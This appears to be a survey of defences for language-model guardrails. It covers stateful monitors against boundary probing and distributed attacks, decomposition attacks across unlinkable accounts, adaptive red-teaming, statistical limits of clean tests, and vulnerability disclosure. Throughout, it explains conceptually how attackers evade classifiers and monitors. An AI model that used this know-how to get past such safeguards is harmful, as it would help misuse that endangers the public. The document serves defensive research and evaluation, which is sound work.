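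Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this delay to the combination of changing addresses and slowing or blocking anyone who repeatedly contacts unused ones. Random addresses alone would not have caused most of it, because there were only 32 to search and a complete scan took 16 seconds. They also point out that the defence does nothing against an intruder who already knows a controller's real address, for example from a compromised engineer's computer. The 50 simulated runs had no violations, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% of runs, which would be far too high for a real plant.

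### Randomised guardrails for language models

There is little direct evidence on whether randomising helps a guardrail classifier. Lucas et al. and Pinot et al. tested image classifiers. Yang's spam filter is closer to a guardrail, but much simpler than a modern one. The guarantees for noisy images are also hard to apply to guardrails, because they assume a limit on how far the attacker can change the input, whereas a chatbot user can rewrite a whole request.

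If a defender switches at random between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the switching affects only texts that score between those values. An attacker who can get a harmful text to score below 0.5 is therefore unaffected, while users whose harmless requests score between the thresholds get inconsistent answers.

A defender with two different guardrails could choose one at random for each request, or run both and block whatever either one flags. An attack that fools only one of them would get through half of the time with a random choice and never if both run. However, running both takes twice the computation and can refuse more harmless requests. If each guardrail flags 1% of harmless requests and they never flag the same ones, a random choice refuses 1% and running both refuses 2%. A random choice is therefore mainly worth considering when the defender cannot accept the extra computation or refusals.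 Anthropic's method of combining two scores is another way to limit these drawbacks.

Repeating a request can get a harmful answer past a guardrail even when the guardrail itself contains no randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a classifier that checks answers may receive a different text each time. One answer may score just above the threshold and the next just below it. A defender who tests each harmful request only once will then overestimate how well the guardrail works.

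Randomness could still make a successful jailbreak less reusable. With a fixed guardrail, a wording that passes once can keep passing. Suppose a wording passes a randomised guardrail only 10% of the time, with a fresh draw for every request. An attacker who wants answers to eight questions would need about 80 requests on average, and the guardrail would block about 72 of them. With one draw per day, an attacker trying once a day would wait ten days on average for the wording to pass, and could then ask all eight questions that day after only about nine blocked requests.

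A fresh draw therefore produces many more warning signs, while a daily draw slows the attacker down more. The extra warning signs help only if the provider acts on them, for example by banning accounts that keep retrying. Otherwise, an attacker facing fresh draws needs ten times as many requests but still gets all eight answers.

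## Detecting repeated probing of the boundary

A provider can detect an attack from blocked requests only if it keeps track of them. Most guardrail classifiers evaluate each input alone, so after an attacker has sent 10,000 variants of a harmful request, they treat the next one as if it came from a new user. Comparing requests can reveal a search for the boundary, because each request is a slight variation on earlier ones.

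A stateful monitor judges each input together with earlier ones. Its decision on input x_t is C(x_t, S_{t−1}), where S is a record of past traffic that the monitor updates after every request. AISI used hundreds of thousands of queries to attack two companies' classifiers, and it recommended this kind of monitoring when it published the attack. It warned that improving the classifiers alone might not stop such attacks.

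The idea of detecting repeated probing comes from image classification. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored each user's recent images and raised an alarm when a new one was too similar to several earlier ones. *Blacklight* (2020) compared images across all users.

### From weak signals to an alarm

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. They designed it to catch attackers who split a harmful job among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless, a problem related to probing. They cite a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and presented the work as small defensive tasks. Anthropic recognised the operation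 by combining evidence from separate sessions.

The monitor first runs an ordinary check, which scores the current conversation on its own for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. An embedding model then converts the conversation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The monitor compares this list with the average list of each existing group of requests from all users, and adds the new request to the closest group. If no group is close enough, the request starts a new one.

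Comparing each new request with groups of past conversations keeps the monitor fast. If a service had sorted 100,000 conversations into 2,000 groups, a new request would need 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

Each group keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The system adds up the k highest scores and asks for a closer look if

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k > T

provided that each of these entries also exceeds a minimum score. Suppose k is 4, T is 2 and the minimum is 0.4. Four related requests that score 0.55 each add up to 2.2 and trigger a review, although a score of 0.55 would attract no attention by itself. The system also reviews any single request that scores high but not quite high enough for an outright refusal.

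A language model reviews the current request alongside the group's most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow the request. It is instructed to give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one. The review could use a stronger model than the initial scoring, as in a cascade of classifiers, but Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both. The gains in their tests therefore came from the additional evidence rather than from a stronger model.

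### How many distributed attacks it caught

The researchers hid 50 distributed cyberattacks in simulated traffic made from recorded coding and web sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and an ordinary conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
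|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, set to catch more | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, set to catch more | 85% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because the later steps of a cyberattack do most of the damage. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor. The rest took longer, mainly because they waited for the review.

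A false alarm rate of 1.47% is still much too high for a provider to let the monitor refuse requests across all its traffic. In traffic with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the ordinary ones. Attacks are probably much rarer on a real service, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of its refusals. The monitor's rules were deliberately strict about cybersecurity, which may have added to the false alarms, but the rate would still need to be much lower for this use.

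Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its scores and how it had grouped their requests. They found that the monitor sometimes put related requests in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare each request with a set of related groups instead of one, and to rank the stored evidence so that only the most suspicious entries reached the reviewing model.

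The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people who write jailbreaks tend to reuse variants even after switching accounts. It flagged them more often as related activity built up across sessions, but more activity within a single conversation helped only at the start. This was the first sign that a monitor built for divided tasks might also detect attackers searching for the boundary.

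### Stopping an automated search

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. The team, which included AISI researchers, built its own version of the monitor and ran two known automated attacks against it, one of them AISI's. They used each attack to try to get 35 kinds of harmful request past the defence.

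| Attack | Success against a classifier that judges each request alone | Success with the stateful monitor added |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, an earlier automated attack | 80% | 9% |

Both attacks send many similar requests, which soon fall into a few groups. When a group reaches a set size, a second model classifies it as an attack or not, based on a sample of its requests. If the model flags the group, the monitor blocks every later request that joins it, without changing the classifier's boundary. The attacker then receives only refusals and can no longer tell whether a change has brought the request closer to passing, which is the information the search depends on.

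Attackers who adapted to the stateful monitor succeeded in up to 100% of cases, so a provider should not loosen its other safeguards because it has one. A stateful monitor is still worth adding against people who run existing tools unchanged.

The fall to 0% also came from an easier setting than a real service. The runs that measured success contained no requests from other users, so the monitor did not have to distinguish the attack from other traffic. However, the defence used prompted general-purpose models, and classifiers trained for the job might do better.

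### Innocent users who ask similar things

Many similar requests are weaker evidence of an attack on a chatbot than on an image classifier. Students with the same homework ask nearly identical questions, and a company's software may send the same template thousands of times a day. After a major chemical plant accident, thousands of people might ask about the same toxic gas.

Such users can end up in a group that the monitor has blocked. When Sabolić and colleagues mixed the attacks with real prompts from public collections, the monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests even without an attack, while the classifier alone blocked 0.35%. They left reducing this rate to later work, and it might differ on a provider's own traffic.

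In Brown and colleagues' monitor, a suspicious group triggers a review by a model that allows or refuses only the current request, rather than blocking the whole group. An innocent user whose question lands in a suspicious group may therefore still get an answer. The drawback is that the provider must run another review whenever a request joins such a group. A provider that does block whole groups could let each block expire after a few hours, or apply it only to requests that the ordinary classifier also rates as somewhat suspicious.

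Research on images suggests another way to separate the two kinds of repetition. The frames of a surveillance video can be as similar to one another as the queries of an attack, so a monitor that looks only at similarity may raise a false alarm. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check, which uses the fact that an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier results, while a camera records its next frame regardless of what the classifier decided. With this check, the detector had a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method, and still caught the attacks. The same distinction should exist in text, since students don't usually reword their homework question in response to each answer a stranger receives, but the published test covers only images.

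### Accounts that nobody can link

The earliest monitors kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could start over by opening another. Chen and colleagues accepted this and measured their defence by how many accounts an attacker would have to create. If the monitor detected a search 500 times before the search succeeded, and each new account cost $5 for a phone number or payment card, the attacker would have to spend $2,500. The protection therefore depends as much on the price of an account as on the quality of the monitor.

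Grouping requests by content avoids this problem, because a new account does not change a request's content. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach furthest by using no account data. One part of their system learns to group requests that serve the same harmful aim, even if they concern different subjects. Another part, left untrained, keeps innocent questions on a shared topic from counting as a joint attack. On their own data, the system recognised more than 76% of harmful aims and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

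Four months later, the same lead author published much less encouraging results. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a harmful task made up of requests that are each acceptable and that innocent users also send. Suppose three accounts each ask one such question. They could belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers who are just curious. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor must treat them the same, however well it understands the questions.

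This sets a price on security. Suppose an attacker needs the answer to one question that 20 innocent users also ask, all from new accounts. If the attacker tries only once and the monitor blocks an average of B innocent requests, then

attacker's chance of success = 1 − B / 20

If the monitor blocks two innocent users on average, the attacker still has a 90% chance of success. To reduce that chance to zero, the monitor has to block all 20.

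Account history can reduce how many innocent requests a monitor has to refuse. In the researchers' data, an ideal monitor could stop all attacks limited to one attempt while refusing 0.8% of the matching innocent requests, provided that these came from established, recognisable accounts. If innocent users also had new accounts, it would have to refuse 17.5%. Retries removed most of the benefit, however. When innocent users had established accounts and the monitor could refuse at most 1% of their matching requests, attackers succeeded 37% of the time if they could try twice and 92% of the time if they could try sixteen times.

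The researchers also tested practical monitors, including adapted versions of TwinGate and Brown and colleagues' design. None stopped the attacks while staying within the limits on false refusals. At settings chosen to meet those limits, the adapted versions of these two designs blocked almost nothing. Without the limit for unrelated traffic, TwinGate refused between 43% and 63% of that traffic. The test was harder than TwinGate's original one because it included 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions that the attacks needed. It also used synthetic programming tasks and assumed that attackers could open new accounts that nobody could link, so its figures do not describe any particular service.

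The proof concerns tasks split into requests that are each acceptable. Probing for the boundary is easier to recognise because it consists largely of variants of a request that the service would refuse, and innocent users have little reason to send hundreds of those. A stateful monitor should therefore work better against probing than against split tasks.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, payment, or a real cost for each new identity. Some providers already check identity in certain cases. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have a physical government photo ID ready and says they may also need to take a live selfie. The check usually takes less than five minutes, but it excludes people who have only a digital ID, and everyone else must trust the company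 and its verification partner with sensitive documents.

Users may also lose access for reasons unrelated to probing. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who said Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Privacy-preserving credentials might reduce some of these harms by showing that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who that person is, but they would still exclude anyone who could not obtain one.

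### What the monitor has to remember

A stateful monitor must keep information that a classifier could discard after each request. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. They stored a short numerical code for each image instead of the image, which also saved space.

Brown and colleagues' monitor cannot rely on codes alone, because its reviewing model has to read the text. The model may read passages from several people's conversations side by side, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. A provider can reduce this intrusion by storing text only for requests above a minimum score, removing names, and restricting which employees can read it. The provider can also delete entries sooner, but a monitor that keeps them for only one day would miss a search that an attacker spread over a month.

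### Choosing a response

When a monitor raises an alarm, the provider still has to choose a response. For image classifiers, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists rejecting the query and banning the account as typical responses. A chatbot provider has several other options, and each burdens ordinary users in a different way.

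| Response | Effect on a search | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | The attacker needs another account | Users banned by mistake lose their access and may have to appeal |
| Limit the rate of requests | The search takes longer | Heavy users have to wait |
| Delay the ban | The attacker cannot tell which request raised the alarm | Users banned by mistake cannot tell what they did wrong |
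| Ask a person to review the case | Fewer mistaken bans, but the search continues in the meantime | An employee reads private conversations |

Bans are already common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, for all reasons, not only probing. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, because wrongly banned users who move to another service instead of appealing aren't counted. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account, which makes a mistaken ban less harmful.

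Rate limits do less harm to someone flagged by mistake. A limit on all requests affects every heavy user, so a provider could slow down only accounts that have had many requests blocked. Anthropic reported 500 flags per million exchanges for its newest research classifier. At that rate, a user who sends 100 requests a day would be blocked about once every 20 days, and hardly any such user would reach ten blocks in a day. But a virologist, whose ordinary work is close to the boundary, might reach ten in a morning, so the provider would need a way to exempt verified researchers.

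Chen and colleagues suggest banning an attacker after a random number of further queries, so that the timing of the ban reveals less about what triggered the alarm. The delay allows some more probing. On a chatbot, it hides only the monitor's alarm, and the user can still see whether each request got an answer. Hiding that too would mean delaying everyone's answers, so random delays are reasonable for bans but not for ordinary replies.

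Human review is most useful before a penalty that is hard to undo. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which are probing the boundary, and its monitor flags 90 of those and 0.1% of the rest. About 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged accounts would belong to innocent users, so automatic bans would hit about 11 of them for every attacker. Reviewing every flagged account at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours, which is manageable for a large company. In the meantime, the provider could limit the flagged accounts' requests, which would slow attackers' probing without locking anyone out.

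Investigators can also follow an operation beyond one company's records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners. Such sharing could help another provider recognise an attacker who moves there after a ban, but it can also lead that provider to suspect an innocent user whom the first one flagged by mistake.

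## Testing the layer against attackers who adapt to it

The stateful monitor that stopped AISI's published attack could still fail against attackers who adapted to it. A test on any fixed set of attacks can overstate a layer's strength, because the attacks were written without regard to that layer. An attacker who knows the layer abandons the attempts that the layer blocks and builds on those that get through.

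In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published language-model defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### High scores on familiar prompts

A guardrail can score much lower on new prompts, even if nobody has adapted them to it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The table gives the share of prompts that each of five of these models classified correctly.

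| Guardrail | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The last column is based on only 145 new prompts, so its figures are uncertain by about 8 points either way. The last three models can't be ranked with that much uncertainty, but a fall of 57 points is far too large to be explained by it.

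The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which is more than a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. This doesn't explain the fall either. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. (This estimate uses the paper's counts by category, because its counts by source add up to 1,545.)

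Training on the test data is one possible cause. The public prompts had been online for some time, and a developer collecting examples of jailbreaks could easily have included them. A guardrail trained on these prompts can classify them correctly without having learned what makes them harmful. Young suspects this happened but accepts that the results cannot prove it.

Other explanations fit the same figures. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, whereas many of the new ones put the request in a business or research setting. A guardrail could have learned to recognize open requests without training on any of the test prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some of them look harmless, such as a question about how to protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a guardrail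 was arguably right to let that question through.

A tester could separate some of these causes by rewording the public prompts while keeping their style and aim. A much lower score on the reworded prompts would suggest memorised test data. If the score stayed about the same, the difference in style or difficulty would be the more likely cause.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall. One detector's F1 score was perfect on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen examples. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but it also proposes a rival detector. The low score may also be partly because the requests in the second test differed from the attacks the detector was built for.

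Buyers need to know a guardrail's accuracy on new prompts and its false alarm rate. Young concludes that they should judge guardrails mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, but a small loss doesn't show that a guardrail is accurate. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost the least, yet it classified only about half of the harmful prompts correctly, whether or not the prompts were new, and misclassified a third of the harmless ones. In about 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

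### Planning the test

The tester turns the written description of the attacker into a budget of attempts, accounts, time and money, and must also set a rule for when to stop. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the budget and the stopping rule determine what the result means. Suppose a team gets its first harmful answer on attempt 200 and stops. Its success rate per attempt is 0.5%, but the campaign as a whole succeeded. A report that gives only the 0.5% rate makes the layer look much stronger than it is.

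The plan should also define a failure. Wang and colleagues' survey of guardrails distinguishes the share of attacks that pass the guardrail from the share that also get a harmful answer from the model. The second share can be low even when the guardrail is weak, if the model itself refuses most harmful requests, and the weakness will appear when the company changes the model. Their framework also measures delay, memory use and false alarms, because a company may switch off a guardrail that is too slow or too strict.

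Independent testers matter because a developer benefits from a clean result and tends to look for failures it already had in mind. These testers also need test cases the developer has never seen. To keep its biosecurity tests unseen, SecureBio says it puts distinctive marker text in the files to detect leaks and checks whether tasks have become public. It reports only summary scores, so that developers can't tune a model to particular tasks, and bars them from training on any part of the tests. It withholds the solutions to its private tests as well. A tester can also hold back whole kinds of attack, which are a harder test than new wordings of a familiar one.

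A defence with a random component needs repeated test runs. If it makes a fresh draw for every request, the tester should repeat each input as often as the attacker could. Randomness in how a developer builds a detector matters too. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector that compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples. On one language model, redrawing those examples changed the share of one kind of attack it caught from 0% to 100%. On three of the four models tested, the published random setting gave the best average ranking score of those tried. The paper doesn't say why the developers chose those settings, but a tester who had used only those would have overestimated the detector.

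Defenders need to measure false alarms on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that detectors would flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts, one of these detectors flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Lowering the false alarm rate meant missing more attacks, as happened with a linear probe on Llama-2.

| How the threshold was set | Real users' harmless prompts flagged | Average share of attacks caught |
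|---|---|---|
| For 5% false alarms on curated prompts | 19.8% | 95.4% |
| For 5% false alarms on real prompts | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| For 1% false alarms on real prompts | 1.2% | 36.3% |

A developer could truthfully advertise a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, yet a customer would get more false alarms than that. If the customer adjusted the detector to bring the rate back to 5%, it would catch fewer than 95% of attacks. This study used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector, so an adaptive attacker would probably evade it more often.

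After each change, the tester has to rerun every test, including those the layer passed before. Tehabsim and colleagues tried to repair a gap by replacing some of the detector's stored examples with examples of the attack it missed. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same repair cut average detection of the other kinds from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the target. A tester who reran only the target attack on Llama-3 would have seen 100% detection and missed the losses elsewhere.

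### Testing a physical filter

For a safety filter, the tester can state the requirement exactly, such as "the tank never overflows". Testing starts in simulation, where a failure does no damage. The tester feeds the filter false readings within a stated error bound, adds delays and disturbances, and lets the main controller request the worst commands it can. The error bound should cover the largest error an attacker could cause without raising an alarm, which was about sixteen times the normal error in the example of Stafström and colleagues.

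A plain pass or fail discards useful information. The tester should also record the margin left at the worst moment:

worst margin = smallest value of (105 − level) during the run

In this example, the tank overflows at 105, the filter's limit is 100, and α is 0.5. The level starts at 90, and the operator always demands the maximum flow.

| Simulated fault | Highest level | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
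| None | 100 | 5 |
| Readings 4 units too low | 104 | 1 |
| Filter recalculates only every 2.5 seconds | 102.5 | 2.5 |
| Both faults together | 107.5 | −2.5 |

The filter passes with either fault alone but fails with both. A tester who tried one fault at a time would miss the overflow, although the margin of 1 in the second row is already a warning.

With dozens of possible faults, engineers can't simulate every combination, so they use software that concentrates on conditions that left little margin in earlier runs. They call this falsification because the software searches for a run that disproves the claim that the filter always meets its requirement. If it finds none, a failing run may still exist among those it never tried. Because the software picks hard cases on purpose, testers need a separate batch of runs drawn at random to estimate a failure rate.

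A simulation also repeats any mistake in its model, so hardware tests have to follow, like those on the F-16 and the humanoid robot. Testers can sensibly start with the runs that left the least margin in simulation, at low speed or with a limit set well inside the dangerous one, and compare the measured margin with the predicted one. If a run that should leave 2.5 units leaves only 1.5, other predicted margins of less than 1 are no longer reassuring.

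### What a clean test shows

Suppose a layer blocks all of 300 independent attacks. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A layer that fails more than about 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. With no failures, this upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

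Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound, which medical statisticians have known since at least 1983, to tests of AI models. A test can easily rule out common failures but not rare ones. A layer that fails once in 1,000 attacks would pass a 300-attack test 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

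The trials also have to be independent, but 300 prompts are often a few ideas in many wordings. For an adaptive attacker, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the last. An independent repeat starts again with different people or a different random seed, and shares no findings with the other campaigns.

| Clean result | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
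|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated attacks | 300 | 1% of attacks |
| 30 ideas in 10 wordings each, if the wording makes no difference | 30 | 9.5% of ideas |
| 10 separate adaptive campaigns | 10 | 26% of campaigns |
| 1 adaptive campaign of 300 attempts | 1 | 95% of campaigns |

The last row provides almost no statistical guarantee, even though it may have taken the most skill and effort. The true figure for reworded prompts usually lies between the first two rows. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group are weakly correlated (0.1), Kaur's correction reduces 300 prompts to the equivalent of about 158.

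All these bounds hold only for attacks like those tried, so a clean result on one kind of attack does not limit the failure rate for another.

Campaigns can still provide strong evidence if the testers are good enough to break a weak layer. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a system that the testers know to be unsafe. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak layers and 10% of strong ones. Each campaign that the layer survives then multiplies the odds that it is strong by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the team also breaks 85% of strong layers, the odds rise by a factor of only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and the one for strong layers is hard to measure because it requires a layer that everyone agrees is strong. Even so, readers most need evidence that the testers could have found a serious weakness, and the number of attempts alone doesn't provide it.

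### How much of a weakness to publish

A tester who finds a serious weakness can tell the developer, the government, other researchers or everyone. Before publishing, Young told the organisations that used the tested guardrails. Young described the successful attacks only in general terms and withheld the detailed templates. Readers could still learn which models did badly and choose a different one.

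A dispute over a weakness can lead to a model's suspension, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

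Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the order after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's findings and built a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Because the 99% figure covers one known technique, it is weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one.

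Part of the difficulty was judging how serious the weakness was. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, and that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It has drafted a framework for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a channel for researchers to report weaknesses in Fable 5. A shared scale would help, but developers shouldn't be the only ones to write it, since they benefit from low ratings.

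The developer needs the full details at once to repair the weakness. The public needs to know which product is affected, what kind of harm is possible, how often the attack worked and whether the repair held up in an independent retest. A public report can include all of this without the wording of the attack. If the developer does nothing by a deadline agreed in advance, the tester has a reason to publish more.

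Downloadable guardrails are a harder case, because the developer cannot repair copies that other companies already run. Publishing the details of an attack would expose those companies for as long as they kept the old version, but they won't replace it unless someone tells them it is weak. An early warning that leaves out the attack method is the better choice, even though it may prompt attackers to look for the weakness.

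### When a layer is good enough to deploy

No test can show that a layer is unbreakable, so the defender has to decide how much evidence is enough. Kaur recommends publishing the criteria before the test, so that a company can't choose whichever standard its results meet.

The evidence required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a defender initially thinks a layer is equally likely to be weak or strong, and releasing a weak one would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. Release is justified only if testing makes "strong" at least 100 times as likely as "weak". With the better of the two imaginary test teams, two clean campaigns give a factor of 9 · 9 = 81, just short of 100, and three give 729. A layer that guards against a less serious harm might need only one clean campaign. The starting odds are a matter of judgement, but writing them down lets others dispute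 them.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This format makes gaps easier to find because each step from the test results to the decision must be written down.

GovAI recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends that companies report results on shared tests, including false alarm rates and a breakdown by type of biological risk, and explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings.

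*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimal standard made up only of defences that developers already use in their products, so a company can't easily claim that the standard is impractical. But common practice may still be too weak for the most dangerous abilities, so meeting such a standard should be necessary for release but not sufficient.

For a physical filter, the corresponding condition is that the worst margin is positive in every tested combination of faults, calculated with an error bound that includes undetected attacks, and that hardware results agree with the simulation. The operator must also be able to keep the machine within the tested conditions, because tests at up to 20 m/s provide no evidence about how the filter performs at 30 m/s.

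Approval of a safety layer should end when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The defender can list in advance the events that would require a retest, such as a new universal jailbreak, a changed model or a sensor error larger than the tested bound, and decide what to do until the retest is complete. A chatbot provider might send questions on risky subjects to a less capable model, and a robot's operator might slow the robot down.
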